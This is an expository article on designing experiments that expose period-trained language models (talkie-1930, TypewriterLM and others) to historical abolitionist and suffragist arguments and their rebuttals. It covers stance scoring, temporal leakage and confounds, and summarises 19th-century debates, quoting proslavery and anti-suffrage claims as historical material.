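# Presenting reform arguments to period-trained language models: order, rebuttals and debate

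## Period-trained models and what an exposure experiment measures

A period-trained language model is trained from scratch only on text written before a stated date, called its cutoff. A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a large body of text. If that text stops in 1913, every pattern in the model's output should come from what people had written by then.

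Period-trained models allow a new kind of experiment. A researcher can ask one of them whether women ought to vote, show it a suffragist's speech, ask again, and measure how far the answer has moved. The speech is a reform argument, meaning a text of the period that argues for a moral or legal change such as votes for women or the abolition of slavery. Opponents published replies to most such texts, and the researcher can show those too. The researcher has to decide whether to present the arguments singly, in a growing series, paired with rebuttals or as a debate, in what order, and with which opposing texts. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares these formats on a period-trained model. The evidence comes from modern models and human subjects. How much of it applies to period-trained models depends on what those models are and what a change in their answers means.

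### Why prompting a modern model is not enough

Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt, such as telling a modern chatbot that the year is 1913, can make it answer like someone from 1913, because a prompt cannot remove what the model learned in training. They compare the model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot set aside their knowledge of the war that followed. The problem is worse for moral questions than for factual ones, because modern text overwhelmingly treats abolition and women's suffrage as right and long settled. A modern model therefore starts with the conclusion that the experiment needs to leave open.

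Prompting can partly restrict a model to knowledge from before a given date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested instructions to ignore everything after a date and reported both potential and limits. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) got better results with prompts built around recall, and the gains were largest on questions related to later knowledge only through cause and effect. But both papers test knowledge, and a model can avoid every mention of 1920 while still judging a suffrage speech as a modern writer would.

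*Vintage Large Language Models*, by the AI researcher Owain Evans, describes a compromise in which a model is trained on documents from all periods, each labelled with its date, and then asked for answers from a chosen year. Evans, who calls period-trained models "vintage", does not count this one as truly vintage, because later material may still contaminate its answers.

A similar objection applies to the century models that Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built in *ProgressGym* to study moral progress. They built 18 models, two for each century from the 13th to the 21st, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. Each began as Llama 3, a modern model from Meta, and was trained further on text from its century. The team then used GPT-4 to compile example conversations, meant to be timeless and value-neutral, that taught the models to follow instructions. The extra training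 makes the output more typical of the century, but nothing in the procedure removes what Llama 3 had already learned. In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2026), models trained from scratch respected historical divisions better than existing models with added training, which supports the objection.

If ProgressGym's 19th-century model moves toward abolition after a page of Frederick Douglass, the page may have persuaded it, in whatever sense a model can be persuaded, or it may have drawn out what the model had already learned from modern text. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. A century is also a coarse unit, since 19th-century text includes writing from before and after both British and American abolition.

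### The models that exist

The largest period-trained model is talkie-1930. According to *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), it has 13 billion parameters, a cutoff at the end of 1930 and 260 billion tokens of training data from English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture on web text, which experimenters can use for comparison. They hoped to release a larger model, roughly at the level of GPT-3, in the summer of 2026, but no sign of it had appeared by early December. Two October releases are in other languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents small Polish models trained on pre-1918 text, the larger with 349 million parameters, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a Classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff.

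Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff, and describe it in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). Its 54 billion tokens of training text date from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98 percent come from books in Harvard Library's collections, and the rest include Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates. Ranke-4B, from Göttlich's group in Zurich, is a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946 and 80 billion tokens of training text.

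None of these cutoffs fully prevents temporal leakage, which is later information reaching a period-trained model through misdated text, prompts or added components. Evans thinks some leakage is unavoidable because later generations chose which texts to preserve, and their choices reflect their own interests. Levine and colleagues mention two more ordinary sources, misdated modern documents and old books with new introductions or footnotes. Their filter missed enough of this material that an earlier, smaller version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-parameter version produces details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced one leak in TypewriterLM, about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to their source library, which dates a periodical by the year its series began.

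Measured leakage is low. Luo's team asked the models about historical events, and even under lenient marking, the model with the most leakage, talkie's chat version, gave correct information on only 0.9 percent of the events after its cutoff. This is less reassuring than it looks because some of the low scores reflect weak models. TypewriterLM's chat versions managed only about 20 percent of the events before their cutoff. The team also warns that social values from after 1913 could leak in, which a quiz on events would miss. That leak matters most for an experiment on reform arguments, since one misfiled postwar history that praises the suffragettes could raise a model's support for women's votes without showing up in a factual check.

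Chat training can also introduce modern influence. Levine's team first taught talkie to converse using etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias of the period. Then a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded its answers, and a final round used synthetic conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. The team concedes that this shapes the model anachronistically, and a smaller version spoke in listicles after the training. Luo's team was stricter. It limited the answers used to train TypewriterLM to words from the historical source passage and a short list of function words, although modern models still wrote some of the questions and chose which question-answer pairs to keep. The base model, the version before any chat training, is the safer subject for a question of moral stance. It converses poorly, but this matters little because the measurement does not require conversation.

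### From question to shift

The procedure has four steps. Ask the model a yes-or-no question and record the probability it assigns to each answer. Show the text. Ask the same question again. Subtract. The stance score is a number for how far the model supports a stated proposition, and a convenient version ignores every answer except the two of interest:

stance score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

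shift = stance score after exposure − stance score before

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher asks a model, "Ought women to have the vote in elections to Parliament?" Before any exposure, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.24 and "no" 0.56, with the other 0.20 spread over other words. The stance score is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.56), or 0.30. The researcher then places a suffragist's speech before the same question. The probability of "yes" rises to 0.36 and that of "no" falls to 0.44, so the score is 0.45 and the shift is +0.15.

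One wording is not enough, because a model may tend to answer "yes" to any question. Asking the reverse as well ("Ought Parliament to go on refusing women the vote?") and counting "no" as support corrects for this. Suppose support on the reversed question moves from 0.40 to 0.47. The average across the two wordings then rises from 0.35 to 0.46, and the shift shrinks to +0.11. Qiu and colleagues score their century models similarly, averaging the likelihood of positive answers over several forms of each question.

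A model's starting support also limits how far it can move, since a model that begins at 0.90 can gain at most 0.10. A move from 0.90 to 0.95 is smaller than one from 0.30 to 0.45 in raw support (0.05 against 0.15), but slightly larger in log-odds, the logarithm of support divided by opposition (about 0.75 against 0.65). Anyone who compares models with different baselines should report both scales, because the ranking can differ between them.

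Exposure experiments read the probabilities a model gives to answers, rather than asking it to write out its opinion, because period-trained models do best on that measure. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions, most with answers taken from texts of 1831 to 1930. Judged by the probability it gave to those answers, talkie's base model beat every other open model scored, including one more than five times its size. In free writing, the period-trained models could not compete with commercial ones.

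A language model predicts continuations, and people who have just argued for women's suffrage usually go on arguing for it. Some of the +0.15 shift may therefore come from the model continuing in the speaker's voice rather than from anything in the argument. An anti-suffrage speech would produce a shift in the opposite direction for the same reason. Presenting the speech as somebody else's and having a separate voice ask the question should weaken this effect, but probably not remove it.

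The period a text suggests is a subtler confound. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that when the historian Benjamin Breen asked talkie 100 times what year it was, the median answer was around 1860. One reply named Buchanan as the current US president and Lincoln as his expected successor. Breen also found that the style of a prompt could pull the output toward a different part of the period. A suffrage pamphlet from 1910 might therefore raise the score just by pulling the output toward 1910, when support for the cause was more common in print. A control text of the same date and length on an unrelated subject, such as drainage, would show how much of the shift comes from this effect.

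*What Do Historical Language Models Model?* argues that these models reproduce the structure of surviving archives, including their biases of literacy, genre and preservation, and do not simulate past minds or populations. Even a clean shift in an exposure experiment can therefore support a claim about which arguments go with which verdicts in the printed record, but not an estimate of how many voters a speech would have won over in 1913.

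### Starting again from the same place

Despite these limits, exposure experiments on models have a large advantage in that one model can go through every exposure format in every order, always from the same baseline. Showing a model a text does not change its parameters. The text affects the model only through the context, the stretch of words from which the model is currently predicting. Clearing the context restores the model's original probabilities exactly.

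A human subject who has read a rebuttal cannot go back to not having read it. Researchers who compare formats on people must therefore either use separate groups, which may differ by chance, or accept that earlier texts affect responses to later ones.

A thousand runs of one model still count as one subject. More runs measure that model's answer more precisely, but they don't show whether a model trained on a different archive would respond the same way. The experiment therefore has to vary the texts, the wordings and the models.

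### Cutoffs and the dates of reform

Parliament passed a law to abolish slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, and the United States abolished slavery in 1865. Britain gave the vote to some women over 30 in 1918 and to women on the same terms as men in 1928. American women won the vote nationally in 1920. The English-language models compare with these dates as follows.

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Slavery at the cutoff | National votes for women at the cutoff |
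|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | Abolished in both countries | In neither country |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | Abolished in both | In neither |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | Abolished in both | In neither |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | Abolished in both | In neither |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 1913 to 1946, by version | Abolished in both | Depends on the version |
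| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | Abolished in both | In both |

The best subjects for suffrage are TypewriterLM and the 1913 version of Ranke-4B, because their training text ends before the question was settled in Britain or America. The more capable model, talkie, was trained on text that records the suffrage victories in both countries, so a suffrage speech adds nothing to what it can already predict about the outcome.

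No existing model is suitable for an experiment on slavery. TimeCapsuleLLM has the earliest cutoff of the English models, but that is still ten years after American abolition, and the model failed every question under the strict marking in Luo's recall test. *Lüshi-1840* stops before 1865, but it isn't in English, the language of Douglass and his opponents. A proper test would need an English model with a cutoff around 1860 for the American case, or before 1833 for the British one, and earlier cutoffs leave less text to train on. Until someone trains such a model, researchers can only run a weaker test of whether abolitionist and proslavery texts can move a model whose training texts already treat the matter as closed.

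Even where the law was open, a model's training data usually already contains the arguments it is shown. By 1913 the British and American public had been arguing over votes for women for decades. John Stuart Mill had raised the issue in the House of Commons in 1867, and New Zealand's women had been voting in national elections since 1893. A model trained on text from that period has almost certainly learned the standard arguments on both sides. A famous text might then produce no shift, because the baseline already includes it, or a large one, because a few familiar lines prompt the model to draw on the whole literature behind them.

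One way to get closer to a first encounter is to pick obscure texts and check that the model has not memorised them. Underwood and colleagues ran this check on four modern models by blanking out obscure names in 60 passages from 16 books and asking the models to fill them in. None of the 240 answers was right. Another way is to hold chosen volumes out of training, which has to be planned before the model is built. A researcher could also show a 1913 model speeches from 1914 to 1918, which it cannot have seen unless later text leaked into its training data. But many of those speeches rely on women's war work, so the model would encounter new facts along with the arguments.

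### Conditions for a valid result

The published study closest to an exposure experiment reverses the roles, exposing people to a period-trained model. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) had 240 British and American adults interact with either talkie or GPT-5.5. Participants predicted how their model would judge situations such as a married woman taking a job when her husband could support her. Before and after the interaction, they rated how much people today and people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest and good. Most people rate the past too generously on such scales. The gap between the two ratings changed by 0.87 points on a seven-point scale in the talkie group and by 0.08 in the GPT-5.5 group, almost entirely because the talkie group lowered its ratings of people 100 years ago.

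Their before-and-after score has the same form as the shift defined above. They set out four requirements for trusting it in studies of human participants, and each has a counterpart when the model is the subject.

Historical grounding concerns what material the model was trained on and whose voices that material leaves out. A library of printed books, for example, contains much more writing by bishops than by laundresses. Temporal integrity concerns whether the cutoff holds in the whole system as used, including prompts and safety filters, and not only in the base model. The experimenter is a likely source of leakage, since a question about "gender equality" introduces late 20th-century language. Interaction specification covers exactly what the subject saw and how much of it the researchers fixed in advance. In an exposure experiment, that means the excerpts, their order and the wording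 of the question. Comparative attribution concerns what the comparison holds constant. Yakura and colleagues point out that no available model differs from a period-trained one in its cutoff alone, so any effect must be attributed to the models' combined differences, including size, style and training. An exposure experiment avoids this problem if it compares one model with itself, but not if it compares TypewriterLM's shift with talkie's and attributes the difference to the 17 years between their cutoffs.

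The team also gave most of the session to short, fixed prediction tasks rather than long conversations with talkie. Talkie is much smaller than a current commercial model and worse at staying coherent over a long exchange, so a difference between the groups might have come from incoherence rather than from its period training. The same weakness affects any attempt to show talkie a long series of arguments, and its context window, the most text it can take in at once, sets a hard limit. The window is 2,048 tokens according to the model card *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, compared with 8,192 for TypewriterLM. The question, every argument and every reply must therefore fit within about 1,500 words for talkie.

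## What each side argued about slavery and women's suffrage

Hardly any of the texts from these two controversies would fit into 1,500 words, so a researcher has to cut them. A careless cut can make a good reply irrelevant. For example, a proslavery minister's answer to an argument based on the commandment against stealing does not answer one based on the golden rule. To pair excerpts properly, the researcher needs to know which argument each writer meant to answer in the passage, and whether the answer works.

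### Slavery and the letter of the Bible

In the United States in the 1830s and 1840s, the argument over slavery was largely about the Bible. Most participants were Protestants who accepted it as the final authority on right and wrong. Abolitionists held that owning slaves was a sin, and that an owner should give it up at once, like any other sin. Their opponents asked them for biblical passages that supported this.

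Theodore Weld, an abolitionist organiser, published *The Bible Against Slavery* in the American Anti-Slavery Society's *The Anti-Slavery Examiner* in 1837. He began with twelve conditions that people confused with slavery, among them lacking a vote, apprenticeship, prison labour and compulsory jury service. He argued that none of these was slavery, because none turned a person into property. He then argued that slavery broke the eighth commandment, "Thou shalt not steal". A man owns his powers of body and mind and acquires everything else by using them, so his right to himself comes before every other property right. The slaveholder assumes that he owns himself, but his only title is being human, so the slave's title to himself is just as good. Weld reasoned that if taking a man's earnings is theft, taking the man is a far greater theft.

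Thornton Stringfellow's *A Brief Examination of Scripture Testimony on the Institution of Slavery* (1841) sets out the scriptural case for slavery at length. Stringfellow, a Baptist pastor in Virginia, defined slavery much as Weld had, as holding a person without consent as property to buy, sell and pass on. He then worked through the Bible in order. Abraham owned so many slaves that he could arm 318 of them, and God made him a model of faith. When the slave Hagar ran away from Abraham's wife, an angel told her to go back and submit. The law of Moses let Israelites buy slaves from neighbouring nations and leave them to their children. Jesus never forbade slavery, although it existed throughout the Roman Empire, and Paul and Peter told slaves to obey their masters. Stringfellow concluded that slaveholding could not be sinful in itself, since an unchanging God had blessed slaveholders, written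 slavery into his own law and allowed it in the first churches.

Many others shared his view. *Slavery and the Constitution*, an antislavery book, opens by quoting a college president in Kentucky and a minister in New Orleans who both claimed God's approval for slavery. The minister described God as "dealing in slaves".

Weld and Stringfellow drew opposite conclusions from many of the same verses. The last row of the table comes from Elon Galusha, an abolitionist preacher in New York whose letter Stringfellow answered in a second essay.

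| Passage | Antislavery reading | Stringfellow's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis 9:25, the curse on Canaan | Weld: only a fraction of Africans had ever been slaves of other nations, so the prophecy does not fit them even if they descend from Canaan | God decreed slavery before it existed, and Africans descend from the cursed line |
| Exodus 20:17, against coveting a neighbour's servant, ox or ass | Weld: nobody enslaves a man without coveting what is his, including his labour and his own body | God lists servants among a man's property |
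| Exodus 21:16, death for stealing a man | Weld: the law treats making a person into property as a crime like murder | Every slave state needs such a law, and Virginia has one |
| Exodus 21:20–21, no punishment if a beaten servant survives a day or two, "for he is his money" | Weld: the delay, the use of a mere rod and the master's financial loss all suggest that he did not mean to kill | The law protects a master who beats a slave to make him submit |
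| Leviticus 25:44–46, buying bondmen from other nations "forever" | Weld: a standing rule about where to find household servants, whom the jubilee set free every fiftieth year | God authorised buying, owning and bequeathing people |
| Deuteronomy 23:15–16, against returning an escaped servant | Galusha: this settles the question | Israel gave asylum to slaves of cruel heathen masters, and the verse treats the runaway as a slave until he fled |

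Some of these replies work against one version of an argument and fail against another. Weld's argument about man-stealing compared penalties. A thief caught with a stolen ox owed two oxen, and one who had killed or sold it owed five, but a man who stole a man was put to death. If the law had counted men as property like oxen, Weld argued, the thief could have paid in men. Stringfellow was answering Galusha, who had cited only the verse on man-stealing, so it was enough to point out that slave states had the same law. That reply does not answer Weld's comparison of penalties, or address the fact that the verse also condemns anyone found holding the stolen man. Stringfellow will therefore look sound if an experiment shows only the verse, and evasive if it shows Weld's whole passage. Cheever's *Judgment of the Old Testament against Slavery* (1856) was still building on the same verse fifteen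 years after Stringfellow's reply.

Weld's argument also had a weak point, the word "servant". Leviticus lets Israelites buy people, so he had to show that a bought servant was not a slave. He pointed out that men in the Bible bought their wives too. Hosea paid fifteen pieces of silver and some barley, and Jacob worked seven years for each of his wives. Weld added that bought servants stood higher in the household than hired ones and sometimes inherited the master's estate. Stringfellow could answer most of this. Exodus lets a bought servant eat the Passover meal and forbids a hired one, so the two conditions must differ. The buyer in Leviticus paid a former owner, not the servant, and the servant's children went to the buyer's heirs. A man in Stringfellow's county had recently given his slaves an estate worth forty or fifty thousand dollars, so inheriting an estate did not prove that a servant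 had never been a slave.

Stringfellow had the stronger argument in this exchange. According to *The Problem of Moral Progress* (Oshatz, 2008), the King James Bible wrongly used "servant" for Hebrew and Greek words that mean "slave", and proslavery critics thoroughly refuted the argument that relied on that translation. Some of Weld's allies agreed. In 1844 the antislavery minister William Wisner complained that Weld should have shown only that the Old Testament did not justify Southern slavery, and not tried to prove that the Hebrews had no slaves.

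Stringfellow's second essay is unusually convenient for an experiment because he printed Galusha's scriptural references one at a time with a reply under each, and most of the pairs are short enough for talkie's context window. But Galusha's letter filled ten columns of a large newspaper, and Stringfellow reproduced little of it beyond the verses. The pairs would therefore give a model only an opponent's abridgment of the abolitionist case.

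### From the letter to the spirit

Opponents of slavery who could not win the argument over particular verses appealed to the Bible's principles, above all the golden rule. They argued that since no slaveholder would consent to be a slave, no slaveholder may keep one. Stringfellow replied that the golden rule means the same as "love thy neighbour as thyself", a command that appears in Leviticus, in the same body of law that allows the buying of slaves. He concluded that God saw no conflict between the two, and that the rule must govern how masters treat slaves and cannot forbid slavery itself. If it did, he argued, it would also forbid every other inequality, including a husband's authority over his wife.

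Modern readers are likely to take that last step as a reason to reject both kinds of authority. Most of Stringfellow's readers did not doubt that a wife had a duty to obey, so the comparison was a strong argument to them.

Gerrit Smith, a wealthy New York abolitionist, had already attacked the comparison in an open letter to James Smylie, a Mississippi minister. The American Anti-Slavery Society published the letter in the issue before Weld's. Smith argued that Paul advised slaves to become free if they could, but would never have advised a wife to seek freedom from her husband or a child from its parents, so he cannot have thought the relations alike. Smith also argued that slavery destroyed the family relations Smylie compared it to. He knew of a fugitive whose master had sold him to a buyer in Georgia and his wife to a buyer in Washington.

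Smylie had also argued that the New Testament gives rules for masters and slaves and must therefore approve of slavery. Smith replied that it tells a robbed man to give up his cloak as well, and nobody concludes that robbery is lawful. Smylie then argued that if slavery were abolished, Christ's commands to masters would no longer apply to anyone. Smith answered that, by the same reasoning, it would be wrong to remove all the idols from a country, because the commandment against bowing to them would have no use. Smith quotes Smylie's claims before answering them, often with the page number, so his letter is a better source of matched claims and replies than Weld's essay.

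Other opponents of slavery conceded much more about what the Bible said. Francis Wayland, a Baptist minister and the president of Brown University, granted that the law of Moses had allowed slavery and that the New Testament did not prohibit it. Oshatz explains that Wayland and other moderates, such as William Ellery Channing and Horace Bushnell, were loyal to both the Bible and the antislavery cause but could not find a condemnation of slavery in itself in the letter of the Bible. So they argued that slavery had been acceptable in biblical times and had since become a sin. In their view, God had taught humanity in stages, giving each generation as much as it could understand, and the principles of the gospel had been undermining slavery all along.

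This solution had serious drawbacks. Oshatz calls the idea of moral progress deeply unorthodox, since it meant that something God once permitted could later become a sin without a new commandment against it. It also meant no longer settling such questions by the plain meaning of a Bible verse, as ordinary believers did.

Wayland defended the idea by arguing that Moses allowed polygamy and divorce, yet Christians now knew from general moral principles that both were wrong. In a letter of 1849, Stringfellow replied that Christians knew this because Christ had told them. Christ explicitly forbade divorce, and by calling remarriage adultery he ruled out polygamy too. Stringfellow concluded that the gospel prohibited two of the practices Moses had allowed and left the third, slavery, in place. Wayland had also argued that God permitted Israel to enslave only seven condemned nations. Stringfellow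 quoted Deuteronomy, where God orders Israel to destroy those seven nations and permits it to enslave others. Both replies answer Wayland directly, and they are good answers if the biblical text settles the matter.

They do not address the larger claim that a permission given to ancient Israel may not extend to Virginia. *Bible View of Slavery*, an antislavery pamphlet, supported that claim by noting that God also commanded Israel to exterminate its heathen neighbours, and asked whether anyone would now quote that command as a general rule.

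Paul's letter to Philemon was the favourite New Testament text of slavery's defenders. Paul had converted a runaway slave, Onesimus, and sent him back to his master with a letter asking for forgiveness. Stringfellow left the letter out of his first essay because Northerners thought it was the only passage Southerners had, and he wanted to show that he could do without it. When he did use it, he contrasted Paul's conduct with that of abolitionists who hid fugitives. The usual antislavery reply makes a fair pair with this argument because it relies on the same letter, in which Paul asks Philemon to receive Onesimus as more than a servant, as "a brother beloved".

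Stringfellow's treatment of natural rights makes a poor reply. When Galusha cited Thomas Jefferson's principle that all men are born free and equal, Stringfellow's main answer was that Jefferson had not bowed to the authority of the Bible, so Stringfellow would not bow to Jefferson. This answer challenged Jefferson's authority without addressing whether the principle was true. An experiment that used this passage as the reply to the Declaration of Independence would make the proslavery side look weaker than it was.

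### Slavery as a kindness and as a necessity

Stringfellow's last claim was that slavery is "full of mercy". He argued that it gave ancient conquerors a reason to spare their prisoners, and that in America it had saved millions of Africans from eternal ruin by bringing them to Christianity. He held that Black people as a whole were unfit for any higher civil status, that they lived better in slavery than any equal number of labourers on earth, and that outside interference might lead to their extermination. This is the paternalist defence, which treats the owner as a kind of father and the slave as a permanent child. It rests on a belief in Black inferiority that Stringfellow asserted without argument.

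*Bible View of Slavery* answers the point about conversion by arguing that the apostles had not needed a slave trade to reach Africa. It cites the Ethiopian official in the Book of Acts, who became a Christian and then went home. On the point about comfort, Weld's definition placed the wrong in owning a person, so good treatment was no defence. He argued that even a slave's consent would not reduce the owner's guilt.

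Smylie wrote that the South was keeping slaves from reading only until the abolitionist "storm" had passed, and Stringfellow later made a similar excuse. But Smith showed that laws against educating slaves were much older than the American Anti-Slavery Society, which was not yet three years old when he wrote. In 1740 South Carolina had forbidden anyone to teach slaves to write, and Georgia had done the same in 1770.

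Defenders of slavery who argued from economics said the country could not afford abolition. David Christy's *Cotton Is King* (1855) argued that Northern and British industry depended on slave-grown cotton, and that the people who condemned slavery were therefore living off it. James Henry Hammond, a planter and senator from South Carolina, added that every society needs a class to do its menial work, and that Southern slaves were better off than factory hands. Hinton Helper, a white North Carolinian with no sympathy for Black people, replied in *The Impending Crisis of the South* (1857) with census figures meant to show that slavery had made the South poorer than the North. Helper answers Christy with an economic argument of his own. Weld and Christy don't answer each other, because Weld's argument is that slavery is theft, and whether something is theft doesn't depend on whether it is profitable.

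### Two ready-made contests about slavery

Two published exchanges from 1845 already pair opposing arguments, because the disputants answered each other. The first was a correspondence between Wayland and Richard Fuller, a Baptist minister in Beaufort, South Carolina. Roberts recounts its history in *Scripture in the Public Forum*. In November 1844, Fuller wrote to a Baptist newspaper, the *Christian Reflector*, at the editor's request. He rejected the doctrine that slavery is always a sin and that every owner must abandon it at once, whatever the consequences. Wayland responded with eight letters and Fuller answered with six, all published by February 1845. Their collected letters, *Domestic Slavery Considered as a Scriptural Institution*, filled 254 pages and were in their fifth edition by 1847.

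Fuller's position was narrower than Stringfellow's. He condemned the mistreatment of slaves and wanted laws to protect them. When Wayland raised cruel laws and customs, Fuller said he agreed and was anxious to see them abolished. He defended slavery only in the abstract, so evidence about whippings and broken families does not refute him, however much it would move a reader. He relied mainly on Leviticus 25, reasoning that God could not have permitted slavery there if it were evil in itself. Wayland answered that the passage applied to particular people at a particular time, and that the command to love one's neighbour now required Christians to end slavery. Roberts concludes that both men accepted the Bible's authority but read it differently, and neither persuaded the other.

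The letters are courteous. Both men open with "My Dear Brother", and Wayland agreed with Fuller that abolitionists were often abusive. This makes the letters useful for an experiment, since tone is less likely to explain a difference in effect. But Wayland was not the best advocate his side had. Oshatz quotes an obituary complaining that Fuller had profited from the mistakes of a stronger opponent, and other antislavery writers thought the case needed more help. Cyrus Grosvenor's *A Review of "Domestic Slavery, Considered as a Scriptural Institution"* (1847) was one of two commentaries on the letters. The order of the letters is also awkward, because anyone who goes straight through reads Wayland's eight before Fuller's six.

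The second contest was a public debate in Cincinnati between two Presbyterian ministers, Jonathan Blanchard and Nathan Rice, on the 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 6th of October 1845. They debated whether holding slaves is sinful "in itself", and whether a master's relation to his slave is therefore sinful. Blanchard took the affirmative and Rice the negative, in alternating speeches. A Cincinnati publisher released the full text in 1846.

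The words "in itself" allowed Rice to set aside cruelty, unjust statutes and the slave trade as abuses, and ask only whether every person who held a slave was sinning by doing so. Blanchard argued that a slaveholder's power came from the slave laws, so nobody could judge the relation between master and slave apart from them. They also disagreed about method, much as Fuller and Wayland had. Rice kept returning to particular passages of the Bible, while Blanchard appealed to its general principles and to common justice.

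A model given this debate may answer "no" to the question as Rice framed it and still favour abolition. Rice presented his case as a rejection of abolitionist doctrine, not a defence of slavery. The question used to measure the model's stance should therefore match the one the speakers debated. Otherwise, the experiment will count agreement with Rice as support for slavery.

All four men were white ministers, so no one who had been a slave took part in either contest. Surviving newspapers do not fully make up for this, because those edited by white men survive more completely than others (Soni, Klein and Eisenstein, 2021, *Abolitionist Networks*).

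### Mill, Stephen and the equality of the sexes

Stringfellow had defended slavery by comparing slaves to wives. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), the philosopher John Stuart Mill used the same comparison to attack the legal power of husbands. Slavery was by then illegal in both Britain and the United States, and Mill argued that husbands' power had the same origin. Men had ruled women because they were stronger, and the law had later turned that fact into a right. Every such power had seemed natural to the people who held it. Mill added that nobody could know what women were naturally capable of, because nobody had seen them except in subordination to men. He also argued that no law was needed to stop women from doing things they were unable to do.

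Mill's separate argument for the vote was that people need a say in choosing their government to protect themselves from it, whether or not they are fit to govern. This argument does not depend on women being equal to men in any ability, so most of what opponents said about women's abilities does not refute it.

James Fitzjames Stephen, a lawyer who later became a judge, attacked Mill in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). Stephen held that men were stronger than women in body, intellect and character, and that a law treating unequal people as equals would hurt the weaker ones. One of his examples was that only men could be made to fight. He also argued that someone had to have the last word in a marriage, as a captain does on a ship. If marriage became a partnership between equals, he said, either partner could dissolve it at will, and women would suffer most because they would be left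 without support.

Mill had anticipated the argument about the captain. He wrote that two people can run a business together without a law deciding in advance which of them is master. He died in May 1873 without publishing an answer to Stephen. Lydia Becker, who edited the *Women's Suffrage Journal*, took up the defence in a pamphlet with the same title as Stephen's book, *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*. For an experiment on voting, though, Stephen and Mill match less well than their fame suggests, because Stephen's chapter is mostly about equality in general and marriage in particular and hardly touches the argument from self-protection. His passage on marriage is a better match for Mill's chapter on marriage.

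### The Appeal of 1889 and separate spheres

The closest British counterpart to the Fuller and Wayland letters is an exchange in the *Nineteenth Century*, a London monthly. In June 1889 it printed *An Appeal Against Female Suffrage*, drafted by the novelist Mary Ward, who published as Mrs Humphry Ward. The July issue carried replies by the suffrage leader Millicent Fawcett and by Mrs Ashton Dilke, the widow of a Liberal member of Parliament. The August issue carried a rejoinder by Louise Creighton, a writer whose husband, a historian, later became Bishop of London. All four texts addressed the same subject for the same readers in the same summer, so they avoid several of the differences that make other pairings hard to compare.

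Ward is much more moderate than Stephen. Her Appeal welcomes women's education and their votes for school boards and other local bodies. Its main argument is what historians call separate spheres, the view that men and women do different work for the country and should therefore have different powers. Men run the army and navy, heavy industry, high finance and relations with other states. On foreign and colonial policy, Ward writes, women's normal experience "does not and can never provide them with such materials for sound judgement". She also argues that pursuing equality in outward matters would demoralise women by drawing them into rivalry with men, and that party politics would damage the sympathy and disinterestedness that gave them moral influence.

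Suffragists answered the argument from experience by saying that most male voters had none either. A reform of 1884 had given the vote to large numbers of farm labourers without testing their knowledge of colonial policy. The Spectator's *The Women's Protest Against Women's Suffrage* (June 1889) came close to conceding this while defending the Appeal. It expected Fawcett to say that so well-argued a protest proved women's fitness to vote, and replied that the suffrage did not rest on intellectual capacity. If it did, there would be no case for giving the vote to ordinary householders of either sex. That answers the remark expected from Fawcett, but if voters do not have to prove their intellect, it is hard to see why women should need experience.

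Fawcett gave a deeper answer to separate spheres in her address *Home and Politics*. She accepted that men and women differ. If they were exactly alike, she argued, men's votes would represent women well enough, but because they are not, whatever is distinctive about women goes unrepresented. She thus drew the opposite conclusion from the Appeal's own premise, and her address would be a stronger text to pair with Ward than any that merely denies the difference.

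Other responses dealt with the women who had signed the Appeal. *Advocates of Female Suffrage*, an item in a New Zealand newspaper, described the 104 signatories as "mostly distinguished as the wives of their husbands". It contrasted them with the more than 2,000 women who backed a reply in another review, the *Fortnightly*. Neither the joke nor the numbers bear on whether women can judge foreign policy.

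Ward also raised a practical difficulty that suffragists found harder to answer. Most of the bills before Parliament would have enfranchised only unmarried women and widows who met the property qualification. She objected that such a law would give the vote to women "leading immoral lives" while refusing it to respectable wives. Including wives would avoid that, but it would bring political division into the household. The objection about immoral women was partly prejudice, since immoral men could vote. But the dilemma about wives was real, and suffragists disagreed over which bill to support.

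### Representation, force and what women wanted

The limits of those bills came partly from the older argument of virtual representation, which held that a person without a vote is adequately represented by a voter who shares their interests. James Mill, John Stuart Mill's father, had used it in 1820 to justify excluding women from the vote, arguing that their interests were bound up with those of their fathers or husbands. William Thompson answered him in 1825, in a book that drew on the ideas of his friend Anna Wheeler. He pointed out that many women had neither father nor husband, and that a wife's interests often conflicted with her husband's.

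John Bright later made the same argument in *John Bright on Female Suffrage*, an 1876 speech to the House of Commons against a women's suffrage bill. He reminded the House that he had supported a similar proposal by Mill in 1867. Women were not a class with interests of their own, he argued, and legislators cared for nobody more than their own families. Suffragists pointed to what those legislators had done. Until 1870 English law gave a wife's earnings to her husband, and he kept control of much of her other property until 1882. Ward's Appeal answered that Parliament had corrected such injustices without women's votes. Bright, the suffragists and Ward all address whether men's votes protected women, so their texts form a proper sequence of argument, rebuttal and rejoinder.

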